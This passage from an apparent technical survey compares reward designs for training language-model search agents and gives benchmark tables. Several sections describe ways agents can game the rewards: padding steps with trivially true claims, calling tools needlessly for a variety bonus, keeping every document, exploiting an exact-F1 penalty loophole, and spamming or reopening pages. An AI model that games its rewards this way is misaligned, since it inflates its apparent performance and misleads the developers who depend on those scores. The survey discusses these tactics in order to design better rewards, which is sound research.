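For example, when λ and α are 0.5 and η is 0.1, a researched answer to the Burma question, with *b* at 0.1 and *d* at 0.9, earns about 1.31, while a lucky guess earns 1.05. On a question whose answer the model almost certainly knows, with *b* at 0.95 and *d* at 0.5, one search followed by a correct answer earns 1.01, while answering directly earns 1.48.

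GRPO weakens this design when every rollout in a group answers correctly after the same number of searches, because *b* is then the same for all of them and cancels in the normalisation. Training then favours the most reliant rollout at full strength, even if the model could have answered without searching. Cheng and colleagues prove this. The necessity estimate matters only when the group also contains other kinds of rollout, such as a correct direct answer.

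The readouts also go out of date, because training changes what the model can answer, how it searches and how its activations encode both. Cheng and colleagues therefore used 300 questions to repeat the tests and refit the readouts every 25 updates. They measured the readouts by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. After 150 updates to the 3-billion-parameter model, the original reliance readout had fallen to 0.589 and the original necessity readout to 0.482. Refitted versions scored 0.878 and 0.786.

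The ablations support combining necessity and reliance. The results are averages over four training runs of the 3-billion-parameter model, tested on 2WikiMultihopQA. The middle column mainly measures whether the agent's answer changes when someone alters the key fact in the retrieved text.

| Reward | EM | Response to altered evidence | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.368 | 0.972 | 2.8 |
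| Readouts never refitted | 0.357 | 0.906 | 3.2 |
| Without reliance | 0.354 | 0.797 | 2.0 |
| Reliance without the necessity factor | 0.347 | 0.877 | 3.1 |
| Without the charge for repeated search | 0.338 | 0.920 | 3.6 |

Without the reliance term, the agent searched less and kept its original answer more often when the evidence changed. Without the necessity factor, it searched more and answered fewer questions correctly. Stale readouts lowered EM by only 0.011, even though the necessity readout was no better than guessing by then, so refitting mainly benefits grounding and search count.

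The deletion test removes the retrieved text but keeps the agent's own reasoning, so it may penalize taking notes. An agent that has written "the entry says Narathu was a Pagan king" could give the same answer after the deletion and look as if it never used the entry. Cheng and colleagues checked variants of the test, including one that also removes the reasoning, and found 93–96% agreement with the original results. The problem seems to be small for their agents, but it might affect an agent that writes more notes.

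### Finding documents and keeping them

A long search produces far more text than an answering model can use, so a search system has to select which documents to pass on. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains a 20-billion-parameter agent that only collects documents, up to 30 per question, and a separate model uses them to answer. Software around the agent stores everything it has seen, while the agent decides what to search for, which documents to keep and which claims to check.

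Its reward treats finding and keeping separately. Let *f* be the share of answer-bearing documents that the agent found at any point and *k* the share in its final selection. The relevant part of the reward gives weights to both and subtracts a penalty for documents found but not kept:

$$w_k\,k + w_f\,f - w_m\,(f-k) = (w_k + w_m)\,k + (w_f - w_m)\,f$$

The rearranged form on the right shows that the penalty shifts weight from finding documents to keeping them. If *w*ₘ is larger than *w*_f, an agent that finds a document and discards it gets a lower reward than one that never found it.

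An agent could try to satisfy these terms by keeping everything. To limit this, another term scores the whole selection with a version of F1 that favours recall. If two documents are relevant, selecting only those two scores 1, while selecting 30 that include them scores about 0.26. The reward also penalises long episodes and gives a bonus for using several different tools.

Jiang and colleagues compared two runs that differed only in the tool bonus. Without the bonus, the agent learned to send many searches at once and neglected selection and checking. It went from using about 6 different tools to about 3.5, and its final selections contained about 53% of the relevant documents. With the bonus, it used about 4.3 tools and its final selections contained about 60%. The comparison rests on a single pair of runs, but the gap is fairly large.

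A bonus for variety is easy to game, because an agent can call each tool once for no reason. Some evidence suggests the calls were useful here. When Jiang and colleagues disabled the checking tool in the trained agent, the share of answer-bearing documents in its selections fell from 0.667 to 0.641, though this is a small drop on a sample of only 100 questions. The agent is also still weak at selection. On Seal0, a benchmark it had not trained on, it found 70.8% of the relevant documents and kept only 55.1%.

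### Asking a judge to score the steps

A language model can judge a search without labelled documents, and it can consider things that document matching misses, such as whether the agent already had the fact. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, used a frozen model to review each finished trajectory. This critic sees the whole transcript and the correct answer, and it labels every search good or bad. With *g* equal to 1 for a good search and 0 for a bad one, search *t* receives the advantage

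$$A_t = 0.25\,\frac{g_t}{\sum_u g_u} + 0.75\,\hat{A}$$

where Â is the ordinary GRPO advantage of the whole trajectory. In the Burma group, the rollout that drifted to Pateikkaya had an advantage of −0.58. If the critic approves its first two searches and rejects the third, they receive −0.31, −0.31 and −0.43. Training still discourages the good searches, only less. When every rollout in a group fails equally, Â is zero, and the two good searches would each receive +0.125. The critic's weight of 0.25 keeps its meaning here, because nothing divides the critic's part by a standard deviation.

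| Critic | Average EM, 3B agent | Average EM, 7B agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.3 |
| Same size as the agent | 34.3 | 38.4 |
| 30 billion parameters | 36.5 | 37.7 |

Training with only the outcome reward collapsed after about 400 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the reward's noisy credit for individual searches. Adding the critic kept training stable, and performance continued to improve. The researchers used the last checkpoint before any collapse, so part of the critic's benefit may come from longer training.

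In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a larger critic improved the 3-billion-parameter agent but slightly lowered the larger agent's average. That drop came entirely from Bamboogle, where scores are noisy, and the larger critic helped on the other three benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a larger critic trains a better agent. Hiding the correct answer from the 7-billion-parameter critic lowered the larger agent's average from 38.4 to 36.6, which is still better than with no critic.

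They also compared several judges with human labels on 20 trajectories. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the labels about 80% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter critic matched them less often. If a judge mislabels one step in five at random, good steps still score higher than bad ones on average, but the gap is about 60% of what a perfect judge would give. Random errors mostly slow learning, but consistent errors are worse. For example, a critic with access to the answer might approve any query that already contains it, which would reward the agent for guessing before it searches.

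Some rewards use probabilities instead of verdicts. Bi-RAR (2025) combines a forward measure of how close a step brings the agent to the answer with a backward measure of how well the step still addresses the question. The backward measure could penalise a step that strays from the question, such as a detour to Pateikkaya. IGPO rewards a step for raising the model's own probability of the correct answer.

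*ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) gives the judge written criteria, called rubrics, and reuses them across questions. When some attempts at a question succeed and others fail, a language model compares them and drafts rubrics about search behaviour. A draft is kept only if its scores differ between attempts and correlate with answer F1. The model later merges the kept drafts into general rubrics, such as "Precision in Relational Query Formulation", and the software drops any that stop separating good attempts from bad ones.

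At each training step, a judge compares pairs of attempts under two of these rubrics. An attempt's score *s* is its average over its comparisons, with 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The reward is

$$R = \text{F1}_{\text{answer}} + 0.1\,(s - \bar{s})$$

where *s̄* is the group's average score. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also shrink negative rubric terms, and they give badly formatted attempts −1 with no rubric term.

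This provides a signal even when all attempts are equally right or wrong. With Qwen3-8B, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%, and the share with identical rewards and only wrong attempts fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. These figures don't show that the signal was useful, because random scores from the judge would also make most rewards differ. Under GRPO, the weight of 0.1 cancels in groups where all attempts are equally right or wrong, so the judge alone determines the update.

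Accuracy is better evidence, and ARBOR improved it on two measures compared with GRPO on the answer reward. Across models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, average exact match (EM) rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points, and accuracy as scored by a language-model judge rose by 2.0 to 4.2 points. The same model served as judge in training and testing, which could have inflated the second gain, but scores from an independent judge showed the same trend. Reusing rubrics across questions also seems to help, since a version that discarded them after each question scored 1.0 to 2.7 points lower in judged accuracy.

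Judging every attempt takes a lot of compute. Comparing all pairs in a group of eight would take 28 calls per rubric, so Liu, Zhang and colleagues compare only selected pairs, and the number of calls grows in proportion to group size. CriticSearch needs one review per trajectory and can use a small local model. Search-G1 avoids judge calls during training, although it has to rerun its tests each time it refits the readouts. Cheng and colleagues also trained an agent using GPT-5 to judge its evidence. On 600 Natural Questions items, human raters found 35.5% of that agent's answers both correct and supported, compared with 36.0% for Search-G1, a difference well within the margin of error.

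## Experiments on penalties and bonuses for searching

Some developers penalize an agent for each search, while others reward it for searching. A penalty is reasonable because every query takes time and money, and its results can mislead the agent. A bonus is also reasonable, because a search engine may miss the right page if it spells Naratheinkha's name differently, and an agent that stops after one failed query will never find it. In experiments, penalties have often led agents to guess when they should have searched. Much less is known about bonuses, because the main study of one never trained an agent without it for comparison.

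### A fixed charge for every search

*SAAS* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) first trained an agent with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50 it searched on nearly every question, and later in training about half of its searches came after it already had enough evidence. This is expected, because an extra search occasionally corrects an answer that would have been wrong, and the reward doesn't penalize searching.

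They then added a fixed penalty for search calls. The number of searches dropped sharply, accuracy stayed below that of the answer-only agent, and training collapsed around step 250. Their explanation is that the set of questions that need a search changes as the model learns. The share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a penalty fixed in advance no longer suits what the model can answer on its own.

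The line does move, but this doesn't explain the collapse very well. A model that knows more answers needs fewer searches, so a fixed penalty should do less harm as training goes on. A simpler explanation is that the agent stopped searching on the three quarters of questions that still needed it. If the penalty also applied to wrong answers, GRPO would have made this worse in groups where every attempt failed.

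Charging only correct answers removes that particular problem, but not the under-searching. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSearch*, gave an agent 1 − 0.05*n* for a correct answer after *n* searches and 0 for a wrong one. They compared it with other rewards on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B:

| Reward | Average EM | Searches per question | Correct when it didn't search | Searched on unanswerable questions |
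|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (Search-R1) | 38.1 | 1.64 | – | 98.5% |
| Fixed charge | 33.2 | 0.77 | 36.1% | 43.3% |
| Bonus for the right decision | 34.1 | 1.00 | 42.0% | 83.6% |
| IKEA | 35.3 | 0.88 | 45.0% | 97.0% |
| AdaSearch | 36.0 | 1.08 | 45.1% | 100% |

The fixed penalty halved the number of searches and lowered accuracy by five points. When the agent chose not to search, it was wrong nearly two times in three. The last column covers questions that no model can answer from memory, so the researchers count searching as the right decision. The agent with the fixed penalty didn't search on more than half of these questions.

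The decision bonus in the third row rewards the agent for searching on questions that the untrained model usually gets wrong, and for not searching on the others. AdaSearch does not penalize searching. It trains the model to answer both with and without search, then separately trains it to judge whether its own knowledge is enough. Its agent made the best decisions of the five about whether to search, but scored two points below the agent that nearly always searches.

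Raising the search penalty from 0.05 to 0.25 only reduced searches from 0.77 to 0.67 per question and EM from 33.2 to 32.1. The penalty's size probably had so little effect because it cancels out under GRPO in groups where every attempt is correct.

Other developers exempt some searches from the penalty. MARAG-R1, for example, exempts calls up to the number an expert makes. Cheng and colleagues apply a flat penalty for repeated searching. Because it does not grow with each further search, it protects long searches but gives the agent no reason to stop after the second one.

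### Charging only for searches the model didn't need

Tang and colleagues' remedy is to keep checking what the model can do. During training, SAAS makes eight attempts at each question, four with the search engine and four without, and sets the charge from the results:

| Without search | With search | Charge on a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least two correct | Any result | 0.05 per search |
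| None correct | At least one correct | 0.05 for each search beyond the fewest that a correct attempt used |
| Anything else | Anything else | None |

Suppose every attempt to answer the Burma question from memory fails, while two attempts with search succeed, one after three searches and the other after five. The three-search attempt earns 1 and the five-search attempt earns 0.90. If the model later learns the answer well enough that two of its four attempts from memory succeed, the three-search attempt is penalized for all three searches and earns 0.85.

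The fewest searches can be a poor standard, because if one answer is a lucky guess after one search, a properly researched answer that took three is penalized for two of them. The penalty also has a small loophole because it applies only when F1 is exactly 1. On a question that needs no search, "Pagan dynasty" after five searches earns 0.75, while "Pagan dynasty Burma" earns 0.80 with no penalty.

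SAAS also waits. The agent trains on answers alone until its validation score stops improving, and only then do the charges begin. Tang and colleagues compared the result with GRPO on the answer reward, using GPT-4 to judge accuracy on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Answer only: accuracy | Answer only: searches | SAAS: accuracy | SAAS: searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 2.26 | 45.8% | 1.13 |
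| Qwen3-4B | 53.6% | 2.21 | 52.8% | 1.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.2% | 2.94 | 48.7% | 0.97 |

Searches fell by 43% to 67% and accuracy by about one point, a much better trade-off than the fixed penalty produced. The paper describes accuracy as maintained despite this drop.

The ablations suggest that delaying the search penalty matters more than updating which questions count as known during training. With the 3-billion-parameter model, penalizing searches from the start lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%. Sorting the questions only once, before training, lowered it to 42.8%. That three-point drop is hard to interpret, because changing the number of correct attempts needed for a question to count as known from two to one, three or four also lowered accuracy by two to three points. Either the method is sensitive to small changes or accuracy varies by about that much between training runs.

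### Paying a little for searching when the answer is wrong

IKEA, an agent from 2025, charges for searches on correct answers and pays for them on wrong ones. Lin, Wu and colleagues list its extra reward in their survey. With *n* searches out of a maximum of *n*ₘₐₓ, it is

$$R_{\text{extra}} = \begin{cases} r_{+}\left(1 - \dfrac{n}{n_{\max}}\right) & \text{correct} \\ 0 & \text{wrong, without searching} \\ r_{-} & \text{wrong, after at least one search} \end{cases}$$

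IKEA sets *r*₊ to 0.6, *r*₋ to 0.05 and the maximum number of searches to three. A correct answer to the Burma question therefore earns 1.6 from memory and 1.0 after three searches. A wrong answer earns 0.05 if the agent searched and nothing if it didn't.

Under GRPO, even this small bonus produces a full-strength training signal when every attempt at a question fails and only some of them searched. It pushes the agent to search on questions it can't yet answer. It can't encourage endless searching, because the agent gets the same bonus for one search as for three.

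When the developers removed this reward from a 3-billion-parameter agent, searches per question fell from 1.07 to about 0.76. They report that average EM fell from 48.4 to 43.2, but the actual drop is probably smaller. One of the eight scores in the 43.2 average is 0.21, where the other agents scored 20.7 and 25.2, so it looks like 21% written as a fraction. Correcting it raises the average to 45.8, which is still clearly below 48.4.

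### Judging every step

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scores individual decisions. The agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, each of which may include a search, and two checks run on these steps during training.

- A search step is over-search if the model, given only the query as a question, reaches the same conclusion without searching. GPT-4.1 mini compares the two answers.
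- A step without a search is under-search if GPT-5 mini finds its reasoning or conclusion wrong.

A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2. A correct one earns

$$R = 1 + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{steps that pass}}{\text{all steps}}$$

If the Burma agent takes three steps and one of them looks up something it already knew, it earns 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or 1.27. It could raise this to 1.30 by adding a step that correctly states that Burma is in Asia. The check tests only whether a step is true, so this padding passes.

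Across six pairings of model and training method, the step reward raised accuracy by 4.8 to 11.2 points over a reward for answer and format alone. Accuracy here means that the response contains the reference answer. Wu and colleagues also trained the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model with each check on its own:

| Checks used | Accuracy | Over-search, share of search steps | Under-search, share of other steps |
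|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Nearly all of the accuracy gain came from the under-search check. Discouraging needless searches without that check made the agent slightly less accurate and more likely to make false statements from memory. HiPRAG's success is therefore much stronger evidence for penalising unsupported claims than for reducing searches.

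Accuracy also varied with the weight on the bonus. It was 59.6% with a weight of 0.2, 64.1% with 0.4 and 62.5% with 0.6. These runs used PPO, which, unlike GRPO, doesn't cancel weights within a group. But there was only one run per weight, so the differences may be partly luck.

### What the measured rates mean

Wu and colleagues report that HiPRAG reduced over-search from more than 27% in earlier agents to 2.3%. When they trained their 7-billion-parameter agent in the same way but without the step reward, its rate was 5.2%, so the reward accounts for a drop of about three points.

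Tang and colleagues later measured HiPRAG on the same base model and got very different figures:

| What counts as over-search | Measured by | Answer only | HiPRAG | SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches whose query the model answers the same way unaided | Wu and colleagues | 5.2% | 2.3% | – |
| Searches where the model's unaided answer agrees with the retrieved text | Tang and colleagues | 15.4% | 19.5% | 6.3% |
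| Questions answerable from memory on which the agent searched anyway | Tang and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 45.9% |

The first two definitions are similar, but the answer-only agent and HiPRAG rank in a different order under each. The two teams used different answer-only agents, prompts and comparisons, any of which could explain this. Over-search rates are useful for comparing agents within one paper, but not across papers.

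A lower rate isn't always better, either. In Tang and colleagues' tests of the 7-billion-parameter agents, HiPRAG was slightly more accurate than SAAS (49.8% against 48.7%) but made more than twice as many searches, so a developer who could search for free would choose HiPRAG.

### A bonus for persistence

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, wanted an agent that keeps rewording its queries when the search engine fails to find the right page. Their 9-billion-parameter agent searches the live web, reads pages and PDFs, and runs code. A judge model grades its answer *y* as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and for *N* tool calls the reward is

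$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + \min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15)\,R_{\text{acc}} - P_{\text{format}} - P_{\text{repeat}}, \qquad R_{\text{acc}} = 0.9\,y$$

with the total clipped to a fixed range. The format penalty is 0.1 for a missing answer marker, 0.1 for an invalid tool call and 0.2 for reasoning that never closes. Each detected repetition costs 0.05, up to 0.5.

A fully correct answer after 20 calls earns 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.99. A half-correct answer after 30 calls earns about 0.52, and a wrong one earns nothing however long the agent searched. Two repetitions reduce the reward by 0.10, slightly more than the 0.09 bonus for the 20 calls in the first example.

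Before penalties are applied, the gaps between grades are too large for the bonus to lift a worse answer above a better one. But when all 16 attempts in a group are fully correct, the small rate of 0.005 cancels out, and only the cap at 30 calls limits the pressure to search more.

Multiplying the bonus by answer quality also removes it on questions where every attempt fails, which is where persistence is most needed. IKEA instead gives a small reward for searching when the answer is wrong.

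Nong and colleagues also halved the 128,000-token context and removed a window that keeps the agent's own reasoning but only the five latest tool results in full.

| Agent | XBench | WebWalkerQA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.1% | 32.0% | 36.4% |
| LexiHorizon | 59.8% | 35.9% | 38.5% |
| With half the context | 22.8% | 15.6% | 12.8% |
| Without the window | 49.6% | 30.0% | 31.6% |

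All three trained agents received the search bonus, but two ended up performing worse than the untrained model. With half the context, the agent kept running out of space, and only 67% of its attempts produced a valid answer. Its tool use then fell during training despite the bonus. A developer who rewards long searches therefore also has to ensure that the agent can complete them.

Every run included the bonus, so its separate effect is unknown. The finished agent averaged 54.9 calls per question, compared with 29.5 without the window. Since the bonus stops at 30 calls, it can't directly explain why the agent goes so far beyond that. The window probably matters more, though it can cause the agent to lose evidence in the longest searches. In about a third of the trajectories with more than 40 calls where a discarded result contained evidence for the answer, the agent had not noted that evidence.

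A bonus for each call also rewards useless calls. *SearchMaster* (2026) describes agents that learn to reopen pages they have already read, which makes their trajectories longer without adding evidence. It adds a penalty that grows with the ratio of page openings to searches. LexiHorizon would count each reopened page towards its bonus unless the repetition penalty applied. Agents have also spammed tool calls in at least one recorded run. The risk is greater for a design like ReZero, which gives a smaller reward for each successive retry and, in the survey's version of the formula, requires only a valid format.

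### Short questions and long investigations

These results suggest that restraint in searching works better for short factual questions and persistence works better for long web investigations, so a coefficient tuned on one could be wrong for the other. At SAAS's penalty of 0.05 per search, for example, LexiHorizon's average of 54.9 calls would bring a total penalty of 2.75, nearly three times the value of a correct answer. Any correct answer that took more than 20 calls would score below a wrong answer with no penalty. Jiang and colleagues set no penalty for their long-search agent's first 20 turns and at most 0.02 after that.

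The mix of training questions affects how often an agent searches. Using the same reward, the IKEA paper trained one agent only on questions the model could sometimes answer from memory, and another only on questions it never could. The first averaged 0.49 searches per question and the second 1.44.

The claim that short questions favour restraint is less secure. If it were right, charges should do less damage on single-fact benchmarks than on multi-hop ones. These are the average changes in accuracy compared with an answer-only reward, in percentage points:

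| Charge and model | Single-fact | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-3B | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| SAAS, Qwen3-4B | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| SAAS, Qwen2.5-7B | −0.3 | −2.3 |
| Fixed charge, Qwen2.5-3B | −4.0 | −5.6 |
| Fixed charge, Llama-3.2-3B | −5.0 | −4.3 |

Scores fell more on multi-hop questions than on single-fact ones in three of the five comparisons. In the first row, a gain on the small Bamboogle benchmark offsets most of the multi-hop loss. The fixed search penalty also lowered scores on single-fact questions by four to five points, so an agent can't always safely skip the search when a question is short.

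The model's prior knowledge seems to matter at least as much as the length of the question. Half of the questions in IKEA's test set are ones that the model could sometimes answer from memory, and the other half are ones that it couldn't. Compared with an answer-only reward, IKEA's reward raised EM by 2.6 points on the first half and lowered it by 2.9 on the second, so the overall average barely changed. In the second half, EM fell by about five points on multi-hop questions and one point on single-fact questions. The same reward would therefore lower average EM on a benchmark with more unfamiliar multi-hop questions.

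*One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) adjusts for this directly. Its reward for saving searches has less weight on questions that the model often gets wrong, so the agent cuts searches mainly on questions it already answers correctly. The benefit of rewarding agents for continuing to search has not been tested as directly. That would require training LexiHorizon again without its bonus.

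## Controlled comparisons of reward designs

Removing a reward term from one agent shows only whether the term helps that agent. Scores from different papers can't show which design works best, because too much else differs between them. Four studies compare designs with more of the set-up held fixed. In most of their settings, a plain reward for correct answers did about as well as more elaborate designs. The clearest gain came from rewarding the agent for finding evidence and crediting the query that found it.

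### Why scores from separate papers can't be ranked

Search-R1's best published average with a 7-billion-parameter model is 0.431. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt Search-R1 with the same data and retriever and reached 0.403. A new method could beat this baseline by 0.02 and still score below the original.

Choices unrelated to planning or retrieval rewards can affect scores even more. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) varied the format reward and the search engine. *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) varied the format of the agent's search calls.

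| Change | Model | Average EM before | Average EM after | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format reward added to the answer reward | Qwen2.5-3B base | 0.303 | 0.389 | Jin, Yoon and colleagues |
| Exact search index instead of an approximate one | Qwen2.5-7B base | 0.379 | 0.430 | Jin, Yoon and colleagues |
| Structured function calls instead of Search-R1's text markers | Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.495 | Zhao, Ding and colleagues |
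| Prompt that doesn't demand reasoning before each action | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.403 | 0.422 | Xu and colleagues |

Most of the planning and retrieval rewards in earlier experiments improved results by one to five points, so any of these changes could hide a gain of that size or be mistaken for one.

The first row also suggests that small models can learn more than earlier results indicated. With a reward of 0.2 for a wrong answer in the right format, Search-R1's 3-billion-parameter base model rose from 0.049 to 0.150 on MuSiQue and from 0.088 to 0.323 on Bamboogle, the two benchmarks where training had barely helped it before. It could apparently learn to chain searches once it called the search engine reliably. The format reward raised the average score in five of six comparisons using base models, but in only three of six using instruction-tuned models, which already follow instructions better.

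### Three ways to credit individual steps

Zhao, Ding and colleagues compared Search-R1's answer-only reward with three methods that give different steps of a trajectory different credit. None of these methods requires labelled documents or a judge model.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method designed for tasks in which agents often return to the same place, such as a room or a shopping page. GiGPO groups the actions that different rollouts took from the same state and compares their discounted returns, so a success counts for less the more steps it took to reach. An action's advantage is its rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage plus its advantage in this smaller group. On simulated household tasks, GiGPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6% to 90.8%.

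Search agents repeat states less often because their transcripts soon fill with different results, so Zhao, Ding and colleagues matched states by text similarity. All rollouts still share the question itself as a starting state. Suppose every Burma rollout answers correctly, some after three searches and some after four. With a discount of 0.95 per step, their returns from the start are 0.95³ ≈ 0.86 and 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81. An answer-only reward treats these rollouts equally. GiGPO favours the shorter ones, and dividing by the standard deviation gives this small difference in returns as much weight as a large one.

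IGPO rewards information gain. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, measure how likely the model is to write the reference answer *a* before and after each search, and reward the difference:

$$r_t = \log \pi(a \mid \text{transcript after turn } t) - \log \pi(a \mid \text{transcript after turn } t-1)$$

The logarithm is averaged over the answer's tokens. If the typical probability of a token in "Pagan dynasty" rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when the agent finds Naratheinkha, and then to 0.8 when it finds the entry on Narathu, the two searches produce gains of 0.69 and 1.39. IGPO then normalises all the gains in a group, separately from the answer reward, so a search with an average gain receives zero reward and one with a smaller gain receives a negative reward. Each turn receives its own normalised reward plus the discounted rewards of later turns.

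Tree-GRPO, introduced in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025), uses only the outcome reward. It completes a few rollouts, then forms trees by generating new endings from random steps in them. Suppose the Burma rollout that found Naratheinkha and Narathu and then drifted gets a new ending after its second search, and this one answers "Pagan dynasty". The two rollouts differ only after that search. Comparing them gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1. These roughly cancel on the shared searches, so the credit and blame fall mainly on the two endings. Because a single tree has few rollouts, the method also compares rollouts across all the trees for the question. New endings take less computation than complete rollouts, so the same budget produces about 1.5 times as many rollouts.

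### The four methods under one set-up

Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran all four methods in the same GRPO code. The agents went once through 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with eight rollouts per question and at most four search turns each. The test used 4,125 questions from those benchmarks, Bamboogle and PopQA. Average EM was as follows, with search turns per question in parentheses:

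| Model and tool format | Answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, function calls | 49.49 (1.72) | 47.23 (1.62) | 49.12 (2.99) | 44.63 (2.07) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, function calls | 45.20 (2.09) | 44.58 (1.58) | 33.77 (2.72) | 41.81 (2.01) |
| Qwen3-8B, text markers | 42.40 (2.13) | 45.44 (1.61) | 42.87 (1.92) | 44.87 (2.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, text markers | 39.60 (2.11) | 41.21 (1.67) | 38.13 (2.01) | 41.26 (1.88) |
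| Qwen2.5-7B-Base, text markers | 45.52 (1.99) | 43.54 (1.61) | 29.70 (1.00) | 40.53 (1.74) |

The answer-only reward had the best average in three of the five settings. Averaged over all five, it tied with GiGPO at 44.4, ahead of Tree-GRPO at 42.6 and IGPO at 38.7. These results suggest that step-level credit doesn't reliably help enough to justify the extra work, but they don't support a general claim that it hurts.

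Some of the rankings depend on settings other than the reward. In the fourth row, where each training batch contained 32 questions, Tree-GRPO comes first and the answer-only reward third. With 64 questions per batch, the answer-only agent scored higher than Tree-GRPO, 44.93 to 38.25. The first row is more robust, because the answer-only reward led at all five batch sizes from 32 to 512. Zhao, Ding and colleagues averaged four sampled answers per test question, which reduces noise in the test but not random variation between training runs. They also gave the methods different learning rates to avoid collapse, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

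### Questions whose evidence was missing

Zhao, Ding and colleagues found that the 2018 copy of Wikipedia used by Search-R1 and many later studies lacks the annotated evidence for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions.

The answer-only agent got 1,697 of those questions right at least once. On 831 of them all eight rollouts were right, which produces no GRPO update, just as when all eight fail. The other 866 had both successes and failures, so nearly a tenth of the training set may have taught the agent to guess from memory. Some of those successes could be legitimate, since an unannotated page can contain the same fact.

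Zhao, Ding and colleagues added the missing documents and trained all four agents again. Tested on the repaired corpus, Qwen3-8B with function calls scored:

| Training corpus | Answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.69 | 44.11 | 43.70 | 42.57 |
| Repaired | 49.49 | 47.23 | 49.12 | 44.63 |

Repairing the corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Zhao, Ding and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the training method. That is clearly true of the agents trained on the original corpus, where the best and worst methods are only 1.5 points apart. After the repair, the gap is 4.9 points, so the corpus and the training method have effects of similar size. With the other models, IGPO at its worst lowered scores far more than the missing documents did.

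Dropping the 3,321 questions also helped. Agents trained on the remaining 5,679 scored about 1.5 to 4 points higher than agents trained on all 9,000 with the original corpus. For the remaining questions, the choice of corpus to search during training made little difference, which supports the view that the missing documents caused the problem. A developer can therefore fix part of the problem by filtering the training questions, without rebuilding the search index.

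### How the methods changed searching

To see whether training improved the queries themselves, Zhao, Ding and colleagues ran the four Qwen3-8B agents on 2,000 further questions. Before each search, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same history. Recall here is the share of supporting documents that a query returned, and overlap is the share of returned documents that the agent had already seen.

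| | Answer only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search turns | 2.00 | 1.67 | 3.00 | 2.05 |
| Recall, trained agent | 37.2% | 49.6% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| Recall, untrained model | 41.7% | 40.0% | 43.6% | 42.6% |
| Overlap, trained agent | 4.2% | 10.5% | 40.2% | 26.5% |
| Overlap, untrained model | 7.9% | 7.6% | 36.0% | 8.7% |
| EM | 64.0 | 63.5 | 66.1 | 59.5 |

Only the agent trained with GiGPO learned to write queries with better recall. It also searched the least, which fits GiGPO's discount on longer attempts. The agent rewarded only for its answers wrote queries with lower recall than the untrained model's, but they returned fewer documents it had already seen. It answered about as many questions correctly as the GiGPO agent.

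IGPO had 40% overlap in its queries, and the untrained model had 36% from the same histories, so most of the repetition comes from searching a third time when little is left to find, rather than from how IGPO writes queries. IGPO was also the most accurate of the four on these questions, so the extra searches took time without obviously hurting the answers. Tree-GRPO is a clearer case of worse queries, because its overlap was three times the untrained model's.

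Zhao, Ding and colleagues attribute IGPO's long searches to its per-step reward, which dominates the update when the answer is wrong. But on Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the IGPO agent searched exactly once per question and scored 29.70, the lowest in the comparison. It scored 43.3 on PopQA, whose questions need a single fact, which was the best of the four agents. On MuSiQue it scored 6.9, compared with 25.2 for the answer-only agent.

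IGPO also searched less on Qwen3-8B when the batch grew, averaging 3.0 turns with 32 questions per batch and about 1.5 with 64 or more. Over-search therefore isn't a fixed property of the method.

The normalisation might explain why IGPO can either encourage or discourage further searches. Because it compares every gain with the group's average, a second search is rewarded only if it helps more than a typical search does. If most of the gain comes from the first search, as it might on easy questions, later searches are penalised. If the probability jumps late, as in the Burma example, continuing is rewarded. Zhao, Ding and colleagues suggest another cause for the failure on the base model, that its probabilities are too noisy to measure what a search contributed. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but *A²TGPO* (2026) bears on the first. It keeps the information-gain signal but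 compares gains turn by turn, so a second search is compared only with other second searches.

### Crediting the query that found the evidence

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, tested what to reward and where to put the credit. They trained Qwen3-4B on 14,000 generated questions, each with annotated sub-questions and supporting passages, and compared three signals:

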